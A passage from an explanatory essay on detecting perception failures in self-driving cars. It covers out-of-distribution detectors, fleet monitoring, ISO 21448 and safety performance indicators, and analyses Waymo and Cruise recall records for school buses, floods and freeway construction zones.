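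The trace a triggering condition leaves depends on the car as well as the condition. Yellow raincoats cause disagreement between the camera and lidar in a car that has both, but may leave no trace in a camera-only car. A tracker that smooths over class changes can hide the scooter problem without solving it. Random samples of driving time can still reveal some failures that leave no trace.

Statistical tests may still detect weak traces of an unknown triggering condition. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts first draw a network of known conditions and their effects on a lidar. The method learns the network's probabilities from data and uses hypothesis tests to select scenes for closer study. The experts then look for new triggering conditions in these scenes, add any they find to the network and test again. The method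 still depends on experts recognising the cause in the selected scenes.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. It is meant to catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed because the network is confident in its output. A standard network must assign everything one of the labels it was trained on. In an example from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a lidar network labelled an armchair on the road as road surface.

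Their detector scores each lidar point separately. For training, they made artificial obstacles by raising patches of road in recorded scans, and they corrected for the imbalance between classes, since a few, such as road and building, contain most of the points. On STU, a benchmark with real road hazards, the detector reached an average precision of 61.3%, more than ten times the previous best. This is rapid progress from a very low base, but the detector still misses many points, raises many false alarms, or both.

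Camera results are better on RoadAnomaly, an older test set of 60 images with unusual objects. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares nine detectors on it. The best, OodDINO, had an average precision of 95.2%. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the unusual pixels, it also flagged 2.1% of the ordinary ones. The paper's own method, which needs no additional training, flagged 62% of the ordinary pixels at the same detection rate.

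Even a 2.1% false alarm rate is high when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose the same rates held for whole objects, and one object in 10,000 were unfamiliar. Among a million objects, the detector would find 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 21,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. Such a detector can help choose which recordings to upload, but it would raise too many false alarms for a car to stop at each one.

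The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of unknowns. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes five benchmarks, which contain either unfamiliar things such as animals and odd vehicles or small obstacles such as boxes. *ALOOD* (2026) uses nine minor object classes in nuScenes as unknowns and trains only on scenes without them. People had already noticed and named all of these objects. None of these tests measures how well a detector finds a familiar person in an unfamiliar posture, or a new combination of familiar things like the worker with the stop sign.

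Methods that score only detected objects can also overlook missed objects because, as Yatbaz and colleagues point out, a missed object may leave no candidate detection to score. Scoring every pixel or lidar point avoids this only if the object left a usable trace in the sensor data.

### Learning from the fleet and its cost

The argument for relying on large fleets is that they meet rare conditions sooner. A test car that drives 100,000 miles a year would take a century, on average, to meet a condition that arises once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet it every two and a half weeks, on average. Ratiu and colleagues note that a developer can then send a software fix to every connected vehicle before losses occur. Koopman reports in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that some proponents see a moral imperative to deploy the technology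 because it saves lives. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes supports part of this view, since its fleet already crashes less often than human drivers while it is still discovering new conditions.

The objection to discovering triggering conditions in the field is that other road users bear the risk without having agreed to it. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a reduction in total risk can hide a transfer of risk. For example, total deaths could fall while pedestrian deaths rise. Retraining may also fail to correct the behaviour. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and suspects that bad behaviour is harder to correct in end-to-end models.

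The exposure argument is weakest for silent conditions. Suppose a condition arises once in 10 million miles, causes a collision in one encounter out of ten, as in the pedestrian budget, and otherwise leaves no trace. On average, a fleet of any size then needs ten encounters and one collision to discover it. A larger fleet discovers it sooner, but with no less harm. If the fix takes four weeks, a fleet with Waymo's mileage will have 0.16 more such collisions on average before the fix arrives, and a fleet ten times as large will have 1.6.

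Large fleets are very good at finding triggering conditions that have detectable but harmless effects before they cause harm, and much worse at finding the rest. Koopman therefore wants developers to look for triggering conditions before they occur on the road. He regards remote assistance as essential for the conditions developers miss, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

Simulation can find some triggering conditions without putting the public at risk. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes a tool at the trucking company Kodiak that adds errors to the signals inside the driving system and searches for combinations that cause a simulated collision. In minutes, it found that perception could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Smith estimates that this problem would have taken tens of thousands of miles to occur once on the road. Finding it in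 simulation helps a company with few vehicles, but Waymo's fleet drives that far in a few hours, so the example doesn't show that simulation can find the rarest conditions. Adding errors is also better at showing which errors are dangerous than at finding the scenes that cause them.

### What ISO 21448 requires during operation

ISO 21448 requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release, and Clause 13 covers its use during operation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that, under this clause, developers look for further hazards that arise without a fault and take any they find back through the standard's development process. If the severity and controllability of a hazard require it, engineers analyse its causes, test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They change the system if the risk is too high, and they then evaluate the remaining risk again.

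The standard requires the risk from unknown scenarios to be sufficiently low. A developer could turn this requirement into an SPI by setting a limit on how many new kinds of hazardous surprise appear per million miles, and could estimate that rate with the Good–Turing method. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detector alarms can also prompt retraining and a revision of the safety case.

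The developer also needs enough staff to analyse what the fleet finds. At six new kinds per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would initially find 24 a week.

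## What recall records show about detection in the field

Developers rarely publish what their field monitoring finds, but US recall reports reveal some of it. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a report with a chronology of how it learned of the problem. For a robotaxi company, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where the cars drive. Waymo filed one report in December 2025 and at least four in 2026.

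### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus as required but then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and some of the new predictions implied that the waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved off to clear the path.

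The cars had responded to the bus at first, so an SPI for missed buses would have looked normal. The problem was in prediction and in a planning rule that prioritised clearing the way over staying in place. According to Waymo, that rule had not caused this behaviour until the new predictions triggered it.

The first known event was on 22 September, about a week after the broad deployment. A car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring found the event, which did not lead to a citation. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate of such events identified the cause. Waymo deployed a fix between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first event. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the earliest from 25 September. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week that October, which implies roughly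 one citation per 1.2 million miles.

People outside the company had noticed too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Atlanta that stopped and then drove around a bus near students getting off. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* also dates this incident to 22 September. It may or may not be the event in Waymo's chronology, because NHTSA describes a car that stopped, while Waymo describes one that slowed to 5 mph. The chronology doesn't mention the investigation, so it doesn't show whether the rising event rate or the publicity prompted the October analysis.

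### School buses after the fix

Waymo believed that the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the district had documented, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Five of them happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software in a letter of 5 November. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old version.

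That explanation doesn't fit later incidents. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports one on 1 December, and the NTSB is investigating two more in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

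The fix could have reduced the incident rate even if most incidents happened after it, because the later period was much longer and the fleet was growing. At 2 million miles a week, the cars drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the broad deployment and the completed fix. If they averaged 3 million a week over the following year, they drove about 150 million. If 60% of the incidents happened in that year, the rate per mile would have dropped by about 80%.

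The number of encounters with stopped school buses would measure exposure better than miles, especially as schools close for the summer, but Waymo has not published it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The fix was good enough if cars now pass stopped buses no more often than the safety case allows, but that threshold isn't public either.

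### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially untraversable water and proceeded at reduced speed. Because the car detected the water, a metric for missed floodwater would have counted this as a success.

Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping, which suggests a planning problem, although the car might also have stopped if it had estimated the water's depth better. A more useful SPI would cover both perception and planning, for example by measuring how often a car stops or turns away after detecting water it may not be able to cross.

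Waymo restricted its cars the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions, an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, use weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that may flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing it. Until the final remedy was ready, safety depended more on how well Waymo could forecast where floodwater would be than on how the cars responded to it.

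### Freeway construction zones

The next case clearly involved perception. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. An internal safety committee began reviewing the six events on 20 April, nine days after the first. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

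On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described a ride from that month in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. He said there were signs, lights and cones. His car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, and a highway patrol car followed it.

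Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the defect to the software either failing to recognise construction zones (a perception error) or giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning error). The report does not specify which error caused each of the May events. Slade's account of a car that tried to change lanes before entering the closure would fit a planning error.

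Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also took steps to keep cars out of planned construction zones and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

### The November 2026 freeway restriction

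By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall report on the problem, filed on 19 November, covers the eight entries before the software update of 6 November and the three after it. Rivers dates those three to 9 November. None of the entries involved a collision or an injury, so federal crash reports would not have revealed them. California's new reports would reveal such entries mainly if Waymo classed them as system failures.

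Before the recall, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in an order that took effect on 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the reason was "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", which had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

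The DMV cited two incidents. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates them to 5 and 6 November. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) also gives 5 November for the first.

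If that date is right, the Burlingame cars were probably among the first eight entries in the recall report, and the three entries for 9 November were separate events that happened despite the update. But KQED reported on 17 November that the Burlingame closure had happened the previous week, which fits 9 November better, so both accounts may describe the same three cars.

Before it lets Waymo's cars back on freeways, the DMV wants the company to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. The November recall covers the whole driverless fleet and has no final remedy yet. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways in every market.

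Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but that the officer was then temporarily obstructed. If the car lost sight of the officer, this resembles the occlusion problem in tracking, because the car has to keep obeying an instruction to stop while, for example, a passing lorry hides the person who gave it. Waymo had completed the fix for this recall by 6 November.

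### What an SPI on closures would have shown

Suppose that after June, Waymo's safety case claimed that its cars recognise freeway closures. The simplest SPI would count entries into closed lanes. Press accounts of the November report begin on 1 October, so they don't show how many entries there were in the previous 14 weeks. If there were none, the SPI would have been met all summer, and by the rule of three the rate was probably below one entry every five weeks. Eight entries in the next 37 days is about seven times that rate, so the SPI would have shown a clear deterioration, probably before the update of 6 November. If there were entries during the summer, the SPI would have shown even earlier that the June fix was incomplete.

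However, the June measures made a count of entries less informative about perception. If Waymo keeps its cars away from planned construction zones, the cars will enter fewer zones even if the software recognises no more closures than before. An SPI for perception should therefore divide the number of closures the cars failed to recognise by the number they encountered.

Closures are easier to check than pedestrians because road authorities schedule many of them in advance. A developer could compare the schedule with what each car had reported by the time it needed to brake. Short-notice closures won't be in the schedule, but several cars from the fleet may pass the same one within an hour, and the developer could compare their logs. This check has the same weakness as comparing sensors, because cars with the same software may all miss the same closure. The five entries on 19 April and seven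 on 18 May suggest that their errors do cluster.

Data for an SPI on recognition would also accumulate faster. A car that overlooks a closure will usually do no harm if it is already in an open lane. If one overlooked closure in ten led to an entry, the eight entries in October and November would imply about 80 overlooked closures. Detecting a doubling requires about ten expected events, which would then take about five days to accumulate instead of more than six weeks.

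The SPI would still not count entries in which perception recognised the closure and the planner drove in anyway. The developer would need a second indicator to find those, such as the number of planned paths that cross a detected line of cones. If planning errors caused most of the autumn entries, the perception SPI could have stayed within its threshold.

Cars entered closures again within a month of the April restrictions, by early October after the June software, and apparently three days after the November update. The meta-SPI for ineffective fixes would flag this pattern.

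### Earlier recalls

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's movement. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days later and filed its first recall in February 2024. Even an indicator that engineers review hourly would have been too slow to prevent the second collision, because preventing it would have required an immediate warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet.

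Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions between 2022 and 2024 with gates, chains and similar barriers. A thin chain reflects few laser pulses, so perception was probably at least part of the problem. Waymo had released improved software in November 2024, about two years after the earliest of these collisions.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled 300 cars after one of them hit the articulated bus described in the first section, in San Francisco in March 2023. Cruise had updated the software within two days of the crash.

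### How the problems came to light

The table gives the number of days from the first known event to the first fix or restriction. The second row for freeways begins with the October entries.

| Condition | First known event | What revealed it | Days to first response | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | March 2023 | A collision | 2 | Tracking and prediction |
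| Towed pickup | December 2023 | Two collisions | 9 | Prediction |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Field monitoring, a media report, police and a school district | 44 | Prediction and planning |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Not stated for April; a passenger and police in May | About 9 for restrictions, 66 for software | Perception and planning |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Not stated | Same day, restrictions only | Probably planning |
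| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Not stated in press accounts | At most 36 | Perception and planning |

The collisions led to the fastest software fixes. A collision is hard to overlook, and it gives engineers a specific event to reproduce. With the school buses, Waymo first had to notice that a type of event was becoming more common and then find out why. The delays are minimums, because each count starts with the first event the company knows about.

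Waymo's monitoring could find the school-bus problem partly because perception was working. If a log contains a bus, an extended stop arm and a car driving past, software can flag the violation. When a car fails to recognise a closure, its object list may contain nothing that conflicts with how it drove. The company then needs a map, a road authority's schedule, a remote assistant or a witness to find the error. This suggests that automated monitoring will find planning errors more easily than perception errors, although six cases are too few to test that.

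### How far the chronologies can be trusted

The companies wrote these chronologies themselves and chose what to include. Waymo's account of the school buses omits the federal investigation, and its account of the construction zones omits the police car and the passenger. Incident counts also vary by source. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus defect, while the Austin district documented 19 incidents and schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

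Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the flood, school bus and construction zone cases follow one pattern. Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, more incidents followed, and it issued a recall only after prominent news stories, although it already knew of several events. He acknowledges that the timing does not prove that the news caused the recalls.

The records support much of this for the construction zones, where 13 cars had entered closures before Waymo decided on a recall. They support it less well for the floods, for which Waymo's report lists a single event, restrictions on the same day and a recall decision within four days. Either the flood case was different or the chronology leaves out earlier incidents, and the report doesn't show which.

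Koopman also asks how many other quick fixes Waymo has made without a recall. Some could be monitoring successes, where engineers fixed a problem before anyone outside noticed, while others could have corrected defects that the public should have heard about. Recall records also omit conditions that nobody has found. Without the companies' internal SPIs, outsiders can't calculate what share of perception failures field monitoring catches.
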